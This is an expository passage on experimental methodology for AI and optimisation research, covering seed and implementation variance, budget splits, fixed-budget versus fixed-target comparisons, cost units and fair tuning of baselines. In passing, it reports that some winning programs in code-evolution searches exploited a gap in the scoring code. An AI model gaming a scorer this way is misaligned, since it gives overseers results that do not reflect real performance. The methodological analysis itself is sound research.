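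*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) already advised repeating the whole search. It recommends running every method several times with different seeds and reporting the spread, if the compute budget allows it. Gandhi and colleagues followed this advice when they applied LESS to a larger set of possible networks. They ran three searches and trained the network from each with the same training seed, which gave an average accuracy of 96.95% and a standard deviation of 0.14 points. That spread covers differences between searches and probably some training noise too, since using the same seed doesn't make random effects in training equal for different networks.

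Later stages of language-model training raise the same problem. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three reinforcement-learning runs. All three started from the same fine-tuned model, so, as the paper notes, their spread reflects variation in the reinforcement-learning stage only. A different fine-tuning run might have raised or lowered all three scores together.

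*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that when researchers resubmitted the prompts that had led to breakthroughs in code evolution, the model almost never wrote the same program again but typically recovered a substantial fraction of the score with a different one. The effect of this variation on a whole search depends on the problem. In three full runs of the system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), the best scores differed by only 0.2% on a circle-packing problem but were 0.937, 0.875 and 0.886 on an autocorrelation problem.

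### The program that implements an idea

An AI research agent tests an idea by writing a program, and the idea usually leaves many of the program's details open. A good result may come from the idea or from how the particular program implements it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by fixing the wording of each idea and having AI agents implement it many times from scratch. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks that all involve classifying rows of a table.

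The main experiment used 18 of these tasks and four ideas, such as a different rule for when to stop training. Agents worked under either a "Bounded" regime, which allowed four calls to the language model and two repairs, or an "Agentic" regime, which allowed a freer editing session. For every idea on every task, agents in each regime wrote five programs for selection and twelve fresh ones for reference. Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs had the best average on development data and kept its highest-scoring program. They then compared that program with the twelve fresh programs for the same idea on a separate part of the data.

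The selected programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 accuracy points in the Bounded regime and 0.80 in the Agentic one. Fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. Ning and colleagues call the difference the selected-code premium. It was 0.38 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) in the Bounded regime and 0.45 points (0.05 to 1.12) in the Agentic one. These figures count every attempt, with penalties for programs that failed or departed from the idea. Crediting the idea with the selected program's whole gain would have overstated the idea's contribution almost fivefold in the Bounded regime and more than twofold in the Agentic one.

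Among programs implementing the same idea, those that did better on the development data also tended to do better on the final data, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, so the selected program's advantage was at least partly real. Reusing that program would have preserved the advantage, so the artefact claim was sound, but it would have been a mistake to expect the same gain from a new implementation.

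The premium was a secondary measure, although Ning and colleagues specified it before they saw the final results. Their four primary tests compared rules for combining scores, such as averaging five programs instead of looking at one, to see whether some led to better choices of idea. None showed a clear difference, with adjusted p values of at least 0.56. The tests had little power to detect one, because every rule chose the best idea on seven of the 18 tasks in the Bounded regime and on ten in the Agentic regime. In the Agentic regime, the interval for the benefit of five programs over one ran from −0.01 to 0.31 points, so a useful benefit remains possible.

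A few tasks also produced most of the premium. On the median task it was only 0.03 points in the Bounded regime and 0.02 in the Agentic one. Removing any single task left the averages positive but could lower them to 0.20 and 0.14. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that an AI judge rated faithful to the idea, removing one task cut the Agentic premium from 0.33 to 0.01. The experiment is fairly good evidence that selected code can make an idea look better than it is, but rather poor evidence of the usual size of the effect. The tasks were also all small, and the main experiment used only one family of language models.

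New training seeds would have revealed little of this variation. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds, while accuracy across programs that faithfully implemented the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Some of that spread is measurement error, because the test sets were small. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50%, a difference of two test items out of 160.

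### Dividing the budget between programs and seeds

Ning and colleagues use a standard formula to decide how many programs and how many seeds to pay for. Let σ_M be the standard deviation between programs for the same idea and σ_R the standard deviation between training seeds for the same program. With J programs and K seeds for each, the estimated average for the idea has a variance of

v = σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK).

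Extra seeds reduce only the second term, and extra programs reduce both. But programs cost something too. If writing and checking a program costs c_M and each training run costs c_R, a budget B pays for J = B/(c_M + Kc_R) programs. Substituting this into the formula gives

v = (c_M + Kc_R)(σ_M² + σ_R²/K)/B.

A larger K raises the first bracket and lowers the second. The product is smallest at

K* = (σ_R/σ_M)√(c_M/c_R).

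For example, suppose σ_M = 1, σ_R = 0.5 and a program costs 16 times as much as a training run. Then K* = 0.5 × √16 = 2. If a training run costs 1, a budget of 180 covers ten programs with two seeds each, and the variance is 1/10 + 0.25/20 = 0.1125. One seed per program would give a slightly higher variance of 0.118, if the number of programs didn't have to be whole. Spending the entire budget on one program and 164 seeds would give 1.002, almost nine times the minimum.

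In the experiments, an average program took 35 seconds to write and check in the Bounded regime and 46 in the Agentic one, while a training run took 14 and 12 seconds. The ratios of program time to training time were therefore 2.6 and 3.7. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if these ratios had exceeded about 13 and 9.5, so the best design was one seed per program. The case for a new program for every run is even stronger when training takes longer. If a training run takes a thousand times as long as writing the code, the new programs add almost nothing to the total time.

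In architecture search, the formula can instead favor more retraining runs per search, because each search takes so much compute. In Li and Talwalkar's experiment, a search took 9.7 GPU-days and a retraining run about 1.5. With training noise subtracted, the standard deviation between their six searches was about 0.05 points, compared with 0.12 between training seeds. The formula then gives between five and six retraining runs per search, although six searches are too few to estimate this well. The budget should still cover several searches, because retraining one network more times does not reduce σ_M².

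### Sampled answers and test questions

A finished language model can also score differently each time it is run on the same test, because it usually samples its answers at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. Scores were least stable on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

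Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. Several of the models had been trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, which scored 28.7% on AIME'24. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on some of the tests, but Open-RS1 now scored 28.9% on AIME'24, and none of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than the base. DeepScaleR's gain remained, with scores of 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on the following year's test, where the base model scored 22.3%. The gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions by stronger models also persisted. OpenThinker, for example, reached 30.5% on AIME'24, against 12.3% for the model it was compared with. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on tests as small as AIME'24.

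Running a model with ten seeds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 30 questions. The base model's standard deviation of 4.8 points describes repeated attempts at the same questions, and averaging ten attempts reduces it to 1.5. If the questions are a random sample and the model's answers are independent, the same figures imply that its average would vary between sets of 30 questions with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, which more attempts at the same questions cannot reduce. Part of this variation cancels when two models are compared, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. The lead of another model, FastCuRL, fell from 7.6 points on AIME'24 to 4.7 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such declines as overfitting, though with 30 questions part of the decline could be chance.

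Each of these models also came from one training run. The new scores show that the released DeepScaleR model is better than its base, which is an artefact claim. Whether its training recipe would produce another model as good is a method claim, which evaluation seeds can't test because changing them doesn't repeat the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) illustrates how much variation they can miss. Its test of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, which is the kind of error researchers usually quote. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds but the same data and settings gave a noise floor (the size of difference that a change of seed alone can produce) roughly twice as large.

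## Equal budgets and fixed targets

Even with enough independent runs, a comparison is unfair if one method ran for longer than the other. Most searches and training runs keep improving for some time, so a slow method can beat a fast one if it gets more time. Researchers in evolutionary computation deal with this in two ways. In a fixed-budget comparison, they give every method the same resources and compare the quality reached. In a fixed-target comparison, they set a quality level and compare the resources each method needs to reach it.

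### Two cuts through one graph

A convergence graph plots a run's best score so far against the number of function evaluations used. If low scores are good, the curve starts high and comes down in steps. For a fixed-budget comparison, the experimenter draws a vertical line, say at 3,000 evaluations, and reads the height of each curve there. For a fixed-target comparison, the experimenter draws a horizontal line, say at a score of 0.01, and reads how many evaluations each run took to reach it. In *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020), where high scores are good, T_A,f(k) is the number of evaluations algorithm A needs to find a candidate with a score of at least k on the function f.

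Hansen, Auger and colleagues, who developed the COCO platform, argue in *COCO: Performance Assessment* (2016) that fixed targets are superior because only they give results with a clear quantitative meaning. Suppose that after equal budgets method A has an error of 0.001 and method B an error of 0.002. Nobody can say in advance how much harder it is to reach 0.001 than 0.002. It might take ten more evaluations on one problem and a million on another. But if A reaches an error of 0.002 after 1,000 evaluations and B reaches it after 2,000, then A is twice as fast, which means the same thing on every problem.

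The same difficulty arises with a language model's loss. In Thomas's experiment, gradient clipping lowered the loss by 0.014, and few people could say whether that is a lot. A claim that a method reaches the same loss in 20% fewer steps is easier to judge, because steps cost money.

The case for fixed budgets is mostly practical. According to *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018), Jansen and Zarges introduced fixed-budget analysis because people mostly use search heuristics to find a reasonably good solution rather than the best one. They may have only one afternoon or one grant, and not know what quality is attainable. A fixed-budget experiment uses a known amount of computation and produces a score for every run, whereas a run that misses a fixed target shows only that the target takes longer than the run lasted. The objection about meaning is also weaker when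 the score has units that people understand. For example, *Optimal Parameter Choices* proves that its new algorithm leaves about 13% fewer wrong bits than an older one with the same budget, on a simple test problem where the goal is to turn every bit in a string into a one.

The choice of budget can decide which algorithm wins when their performance curves cross. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) compared CMA-ES with BFGS, a classical method that follows estimated slopes, using 15 runs of each. On one ten-dimensional COCO function, BFGS was ahead between 50 and about 3,160 evaluations, and CMA-ES was ahead after that. On another function, three algorithms each led at different budgets.

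López-Ibáñez and colleagues therefore recommend the empirical attainment function, which gives, for every budget t and every score z, the share of runs that had reached z by evaluation t. It shows results at any fixed budget (a vertical cut) or for any fixed target (a horizontal cut). They also consider COCO's preset targets somewhat arbitrary. When they ranked 211 algorithms with the attainment function instead of COCO's usual 51 targets, the two rankings differed by 65 swaps of neighbouring algorithms.

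On a test function, one long run gives usable readings for all smaller budgets, but in neural network training each budget may need its own run. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of the planned run, and much of the improvement comes then, so a run planned for 10,000 steps tends to look worse at step 5,000 than a run planned for 5,000 steps would. Noise also makes fixed targets less reliable. If the validation loss fluctuates, the first reading below the target may be luck, and a program that checks its loss more often has more chances of a lucky reading.

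AI researchers use both kinds of comparison. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes AlgoPerf, a benchmark in which training algorithms compete to reach a validation target in the least wall-clock time. Each of its nine training tasks has its own target and maximum running time. On the language-modelling task, for example, algorithms must reach a perplexity of 22.2995 within 31,967 seconds, or just under nine hours. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Autoresearch instead gives every training run the same budget of five minutes.

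### Average runtime

With a fixed target, some runs may fail. Leaving them out would make a method that succeeds quickly but rarely look better than it is. COCO therefore uses the average runtime, which is the total number of evaluations in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of runs that reached the target. The total excludes evaluations made after a run reaches the target.

Suppose method A reaches the target in 10 of 15 runs, after 2,000 evaluations each time, and gives up after 10,000 evaluations in the other five. Its average runtime is

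(10 × 2,000 + 5 × 10,000)/10 = 7,000 evaluations.

Method B reaches the target after 5,000 evaluations in every run, so it is faster than A by average runtime. But at a fixed budget of 3,000 evaluations, A is ahead, because two-thirds of its runs have reached the target and none of B's have.

The formula estimates what it costs to restart a method until it succeeds. If p is the chance of success, there are on average (1 − p)/p failed runs before the first success, so the expected cost is

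E(successful run) + ((1 − p)/p) × E(failed run).

For A, that is 2,000 + 0.5 × 10,000, which is again 7,000.

An average says little about how much the cost varies, so Hansen and colleagues also simulate restarts. They draw one of the recorded runs at random, put it back, and draw again until they get a successful one. The evaluations in all the drawn runs add up to one simulated runtime. They repeat this a hundred times or more and plot the share of simulated runtimes that fall within each budget, which is the empirical distribution of runtimes. In the example, the expected shares are:

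| Evaluations spent | A, restarted after each failure | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 67% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 100% |

A is the better choice for someone with a deadline at 3,000 evaluations. But someone who has to solve many such problems and pays for every evaluation should choose B, because A's occasional long failures use more evaluations than its quick successes save.

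COCO pools such runtimes over many functions and targets. *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers in a Black-Box Setting* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical suite as having 20 to 100 functions, 5 to 15 instances of each, and up to about 100 targets. COCO doesn't pool problems with different numbers of variables, because users know that number in advance and can choose an algorithm accordingly.

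The average runtime depends heavily on how long failed runs continue. If A had stopped its failed runs after 3,000 evaluations instead of 10,000, its average runtime would have been 3,500, and it would have beaten B. With a limit of 6,000, the two would have tied. Hansen and colleagues warn about this effect, but they add that the rule for when to stop can be a relevant part of a method. If the experimenter set the limit only for the benchmark, and fewer than half the runs succeeded, the average runtime probably makes the method look too slow.

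Average runtime also takes many runs to estimate. With 10 successes in 15 runs, a 95% confidence interval for A's true success rate is about 42% to 85%. The corresponding average runtimes are about 16,000 and 3,800, so 15 runs are too few to establish that B is faster. Hansen and colleagues note that even 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none. If a method never reaches the target, its average runtime is undefined.

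AI research has used the same idea, with money in place of evaluations. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's average cost per attempt by its success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer. For method A, dividing 4,667 evaluations per run by a success rate of two-thirds again gives 7,000. Using this measure, Erol and colleagues found that the reasoning models of the time were the cheapest option for difficult mathematics despite their higher price per token, and that asking a model several times and taking the majority answer rarely raised accuracy enough to justify the cost. The measure assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and stop paying for more attempts, which is harder without an automatic evaluator.

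### What to count

COCO measures an algorithm's runtime in function evaluations. Hansen and colleagues prefer this to computing time because the count does not depend on the programming language, the programmer's style or the machine. It works when evaluations take up most of the computation and each takes about the same amount. In AI, several units are plausible, but each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it leaves out | Methods it tends to favour |
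|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Work done between evaluations | Agents that test ideas privately before submitting them |
| Training steps | The time each step takes | Optimisers with slow but effective steps |
| Tokens | The size and price of the model | Methods that use a few answers from a large model |
| Wall-clock time | The number of machines | Methods that run in parallel |
| Dollars | Anything the user gets free | Methods that suit current prices |
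| Energy | Waiting time and the cost of equipment | Methods that suit efficient hardware |

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *AgenticEvolve* how much work a system can do between official evaluations. In their code-evolution system, an AI agent may write and run up to ten experiments before it submits a program for official evaluation. They compared it with OpenEvolve on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines, using three language models and five runs for each combination of task and model. In five of the six combinations, AgenticEvolve needed at most 20 evaluations to match the quality OpenEvolve reached after 180 iterations.

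When budgets were measured in dollars, the lead depended on the language model. On bin packing with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a complete run cost $1.08 for AgenticEvolve and $3.06 for OpenEvolve. With GLM-5.3-Flash, AgenticEvolve cost $4.48 and OpenEvolve cost $0.69, and at equal cost the two systems did about equally well. AgenticEvolve sends its whole growing conversation to the model with every request. Providers charge a reduced price for such repeated input, but GLM's reduced price was ten times DeepSeek's, and repeated input made up about 87% of AgenticEvolve's cost with GLM. At DeepSeek's rate for repeated input, the $4.48 run would have cost about $1. A provider could therefore change the result of an equal-cost comparison by changing its prices.

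Evaluation counts can become meaningless if an agent has the evaluator's data. Peng and colleagues also tested several systems on twelve problems of finding the equation behind a dataset. SR-Scientist, an existing agent, used only 83 official evaluations, compared with 316 for AgenticEvolve and 12,000 for an older system, LLM-SR. But SR-Scientist also made 5,421 calls to a data-analysis tool with access to the training data, so it could do most of its testing without the evaluator. For all twelve problems, SR-Scientist and AgenticEvolve each cost about $6.60, while LLM-SR cost $111.

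In model training, comparisons by steps and by time can also give different results. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) presents PrePO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models. PrePO reached the peak score of GRPO, a standard method, in 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer steps, but each step took about 1.5 times as long, so PrePO was 2.1 to 3.4 times faster in wall-clock time. PrePO is faster by either measure, but a method with a smaller lead in steps could have lost that lead when measured by time.

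*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) timed 100 training steps with each of several optimisers, on models of 30 million to 1 billion parameters. Signum was the fastest and SOAP the slowest, so a comparison at equal steps gives SOAP more computing time than the others. The test probably exaggerates the differences because it used small batches on a single GPU. An optimiser's own calculations take about the same time whatever the batch size, so they take up a smaller share of each step's time when batches are larger.

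A result measured in wall-clock time depends on the equipment used. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), which analyses AlgoPerf's earlier competition, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* use the same benchmark target for predicting clicks on advertisements, but the time limit rose from 7,703 seconds in the first to 8,915 in the second. Energy would be a more physical measure than dollars, but people who use a model over the internet usually can't measure it.

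Code-evolution papers usually count proposals, or candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 600 searches and found that a proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and the search strategy, because each prompt contains the current program and a growing archive of earlier ones. On one task, one strategy used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of proposals. Counting calls to the model instead hardly helped, since later calls contain longer prompts. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing different models, though. *CodeEvolve* beat an earlier record for packing 26 circles after about 400 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, for about $35. With a smaller open model, it needed about 900 calls but only $6.

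No single unit suits everyone, because researchers are short of different resources. For a claim about a method, the natural unit is whichever resource the intended users are short of. An author can also record several units and let readers convert between them, which takes little extra work because the logs already contain the tokens and times. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) gives three code-evolution methods equal budgets at fixed token prices and records the scores after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget. Readers can use these four vertical cuts from the same runs to see whether the lead changes as more of the budget is spent.

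### Many short searches or a few long ones

The same total budget can be divided in different ways. With 800 proposals, a researcher can run one search for 800 iterations, or run forty searches for 20 iterations each and keep the best result. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues examined how much this choice matters. They ran 40 searches with each of three strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each of five tasks. Each search ran for 200 iterations, giving 8,000 proposals for each strategy on each task. They kept the language model (GPT-5 mini) and the evaluators the same throughout.

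Oved and colleagues used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of k seeds and t iterations per seed. For each possible choice of k seeds from the 40, they took the highest score that any of those seeds had found after t iterations, then averaged over all the choices. The budget is k × t, so they could also find which split gives the highest expected score for any given budget.

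The best split between seeds and iterations differed widely between strategies. On PRISM, a task about distributing language models across servers, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. Imposing either split on both strategies would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Long searches were also sometimes wasteful. With up to 8,000 proposals available, EvoX did best on PRISM with 32 seeds of 60 iterations each, which used less than a quarter of them.

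The ranking of the strategies also depended on the number of seeds. The table gives the expected best score after 200 iterations, and higher is better. (It omits a transaction-scheduling task, on which some winning programs exploited a gap in the scoring code.)

| Task | Seeds | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
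| Heilbronn triangles (hundredths) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| PRISM | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | 26.285 |
| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |

EvoX went from last place to first on Cloudcast, a data-transfer task. It also overtook AdaEvolve on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The leader stayed the same on the other two tasks in the table, although AdaEvolve's lead on PRISM grew from 0.03 to 0.53.

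The figures for forty seeds are less reliable than they look because only 40 seeds exist. The "expected" best of forty is therefore the highest score any of them reached, which a single lucky search can determine. In their later study of tokens, Oved and colleagues also found that a leading EvoX program's transfer costs on Cloudcast were misstated, so part of EvoX's lead there may be false. The general point doesn't depend on that case, because the best splits on PRISM differ greatly at a budget that allows many different sets of seeds.

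Oved and colleagues recommend that researchers publish scores for the whole range of seeds and iterations, and choose the number of iterations separately for each strategy and task. They acknowledge that this is expensive, and that nobody can yet predict the best split between seeds and iterations without trying many. In their experiment, the 40 searches for one strategy on one task used 194 million tokens on average.

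### Simple sampling with the same money

A complicated search that beats a simple one may just have used more resources. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine mathematical problems that Google DeepMind had used to demonstrate AlphaEvolve, its code-evolution system. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. They gave each method $20 per problem, the same family of language models (Gemini 2.5) and the same prompt, which contained little mathematical advice.

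One study compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in rounds of 20 programs. From the second round on, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous round, chosen at random from those that ran without errors. Unlike evolution, neither method deliberately builds on the best programs.

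Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. With single runs and so close a result, the experiment cannot show whether sequential sampling or ShinkaEvolve is better. It does undermine the assumption that ShinkaEvolve's extra components give it a large advantage at this budget.

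The choice of unit mattered little here. When Gideoni and colleagues counted evaluated programs instead of dollars, the simple methods did only slightly worse. In wall-clock time they did much better, needing one to three hours per problem against about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many samples can run at once. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They also ran ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours, in which sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six. (A further experiment, on designing chains of calls to a language model, mainly concerned noisy scores.)

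In the token study, Oved and colleagues tested the same idea with many more runs. A sample from a fresh prompt used only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, so they could draw about six independent samples with the tokens needed for one evolutionary proposal. At equal tokens, and with the programs that had exploited the scoring code excluded, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. It was ahead by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

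Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact, which seems too strong. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens reduced the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest apparent advantage, a factor of five, disappeared because they removed a program that had exploited the scoring code. A difference of 5% is also not necessarily small. On circle packing, EvoX was ahead by 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve's new record improved on the old one by 0.07%. This example illustrates the COCO developers' objection to fixed budgets. A fixed-target comparison would have shown how many tokens sampling needs to find an equally good packing, if it ever finds one.

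The comparison also stopped where the pool of samples ran out, after about a fifth of the evolutionary proposals. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the score by at most 3.6%, while the evolutionary searches were still improving, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution. The result also depended on the language model, as evolution with Gemini 2.5 Flash led by 30% on average at equal tokens on the three systems tasks.

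Other experiments favour evolution more clearly, though they did not equalise token use. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, running ten searches of 64 proposals for each method. The evolutionary searches kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the initial draws. In *CodeEvolve*, a version that repeatedly sent the model the same prompt and starting program did worse than the full system on every mathematical problem tested. Both comparisons counted proposals or evaluations, so if the evolutionary prompts were longer by the same proportion as in the token study, repeated prompting got only a fraction of the tokens. Even so, more samples would have helped little where its results had already levelled off.

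Equal spending also doesn't make a comparison fair if one method gets better instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes and paying attention to the corners. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. This is weak evidence, since even if the hints had no effect, there would be a 20% chance that three of the four successes came from the runs with hints. But if the success rates are right, a user without the hints needs an average of three runs per success instead of one, and this difference could be mistaken for a more efficient search. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's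 typical mistakes.

The largest gain came from changing the problem that the programs had to solve. One of the nine tasks is to find a function that gives the lowest possible bound in an "uncertainty inequality", which limits how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. These searches adjusted only a few coefficients of a polynomial. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods found a bound of 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. They enlarged the search space for only this problem, but on three others they showed that restricting it makes every method's result worse.

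## Tuning effort as part of the budget

Equal budgets apply only once the runs begin, after researchers have chosen each method's settings. These settings, called hyperparameters in machine learning, include the population size of an evolutionary algorithm and the learning rate of an optimiser, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Finding good values takes trial runs, which papers often leave out of the budget they report. The inventors of a new method have usually made many such runs by the time they publish, while the method they compare it with may still use default values or values borrowed from another paper.

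The rule in evolutionary computation is to tune each method separately, with the same procedure and the same effort, and to report that effort.

### How shared settings create a gap

Giving both methods identical settings looks fair, but it can favour one of them. Let L_A(θ) be the average loss of method A with settings θ, and let L_A* be its loss with the best settings for A. If methods A and B both use the settings θ₀, then

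L_A(θ₀) − L_B(θ₀) = (L_A* − L_B*) + [(L_A(θ₀) − L_A*) − (L_B(θ₀) − L_B*)].

The left side is B's measured lead. The first term on the right is B's lead when both methods are well tuned. The term in square brackets is how much A loses by using θ₀ instead of its own best settings, minus how much B loses. More runs at θ₀ measure the left side more precisely, but they can't separate the two terms on the right.

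In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured both terms for a variant of Muon, a recent optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Muon is normally used with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and the variant weakens this decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, which a formula predicted from an earlier model's recipe, the variant led by 0.0350 bits per byte (a measure of loss), equivalent to a 1.52-fold saving in compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the lead fell to 0.0026, a 1.03-fold saving. The bracketed term accounted for the other 0.0324, more than 90% of the original lead.

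The shared setting had far too much weight decay for either version. The best product of learning rate and weight decay was about 19% of the shared value for ordinary Muon and 26% for the variant. Over a whole run, the variant applies 73% as much decay as ordinary Muon with the same settings, so the shared setting was closer to the right amount for the variant.

The variant still had a small advantage. It won in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds, and in a simpler analysis its lead after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 as the models became eight times larger. The evidence for this growth is weak, because Xin used one seed per setting at the larger sizes and some of the estimated best settings lay outside the range tested. The largest model had only 15 million active parameters (those used for any one token).

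### Making equal effort checkable

When researchers tune by hand, readers can hardly check whether they tried equally hard with each method. An automatic configurator, such as irace, takes a list of settings with their permitted ranges, a set of practice problems and a fixed number of runs, and returns the best settings it finds. If every method gets the same number of runs, authors can report that number and other people can reproduce the tuning. Someone still has to choose the ranges, though, and giving a method a narrow range around a known good value can help it as much as many extra runs would.

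The same approach works for neural networks. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimisers for models that generate data by gradually removing noise. Optuna, an automatic tuner, ran 100 trials per optimiser on two datasets and 50 on two others. Each trial used at most 20% of the full training budget, and the tuner stopped unpromising trials early. Three full training runs, each with a different seed, then used the winning settings. Tuning and final runs together took about 1,400 GPU-hours. Settings that do well in these short trials may not be the best for a full run.

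### What remains of the claimed speedups

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models. Papers introducing Muon, Sophia, MARS and several other rivals claimed that the new optimisers reached the same loss about twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals and found that the usual AdamW baseline was weak. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A rival no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed of training.

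Wen and colleagues started tuning each optimiser from settings similar to those its inventors had published. They tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then moved on to the next setting, repeating this until no change helped. In one example, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They tuned every optimiser this way for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more combinations they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated the settings.

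They then made a fixed-target comparison by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and reading off how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, work on whole matrices. Their speedup was about 1.3 to 1.4 on the smaller models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where their lower loss no longer led to better scores on other benchmarks. SOAP's inventors, who had tuned AdamW separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, which was closer to the new results than the claims of twofold gains.

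*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, another large study from 2025, ranked the optimizers differently. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models for it, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. AdEMAMix and MARS were clearly the best on their largest ordinary models, which had 720 million parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon well ahead of MARS.

Wen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. For larger models, Semenov and colleagues also reused learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller ones, but Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked better for models of a similar size.

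Later work supports the first reason. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimisers for every batch size, always training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but with 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo and Muon. The experiment shows that rankings can depend on batch size, but it doesn't settle this dispute because they did not test MARS or AdEMAMix.

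Semenov and colleagues also showed that settings borrowed from popular software can determine which optimizer wins a comparison. That software typically used little weight decay, added an extra term to the loss and let the learning rate fall only to 10% of its peak. SOAP had beaten AdamW in earlier work with such settings. When Semenov and colleagues used more weight decay, removed the extra term and let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, AdamW beat SOAP on a 583-million-parameter model.

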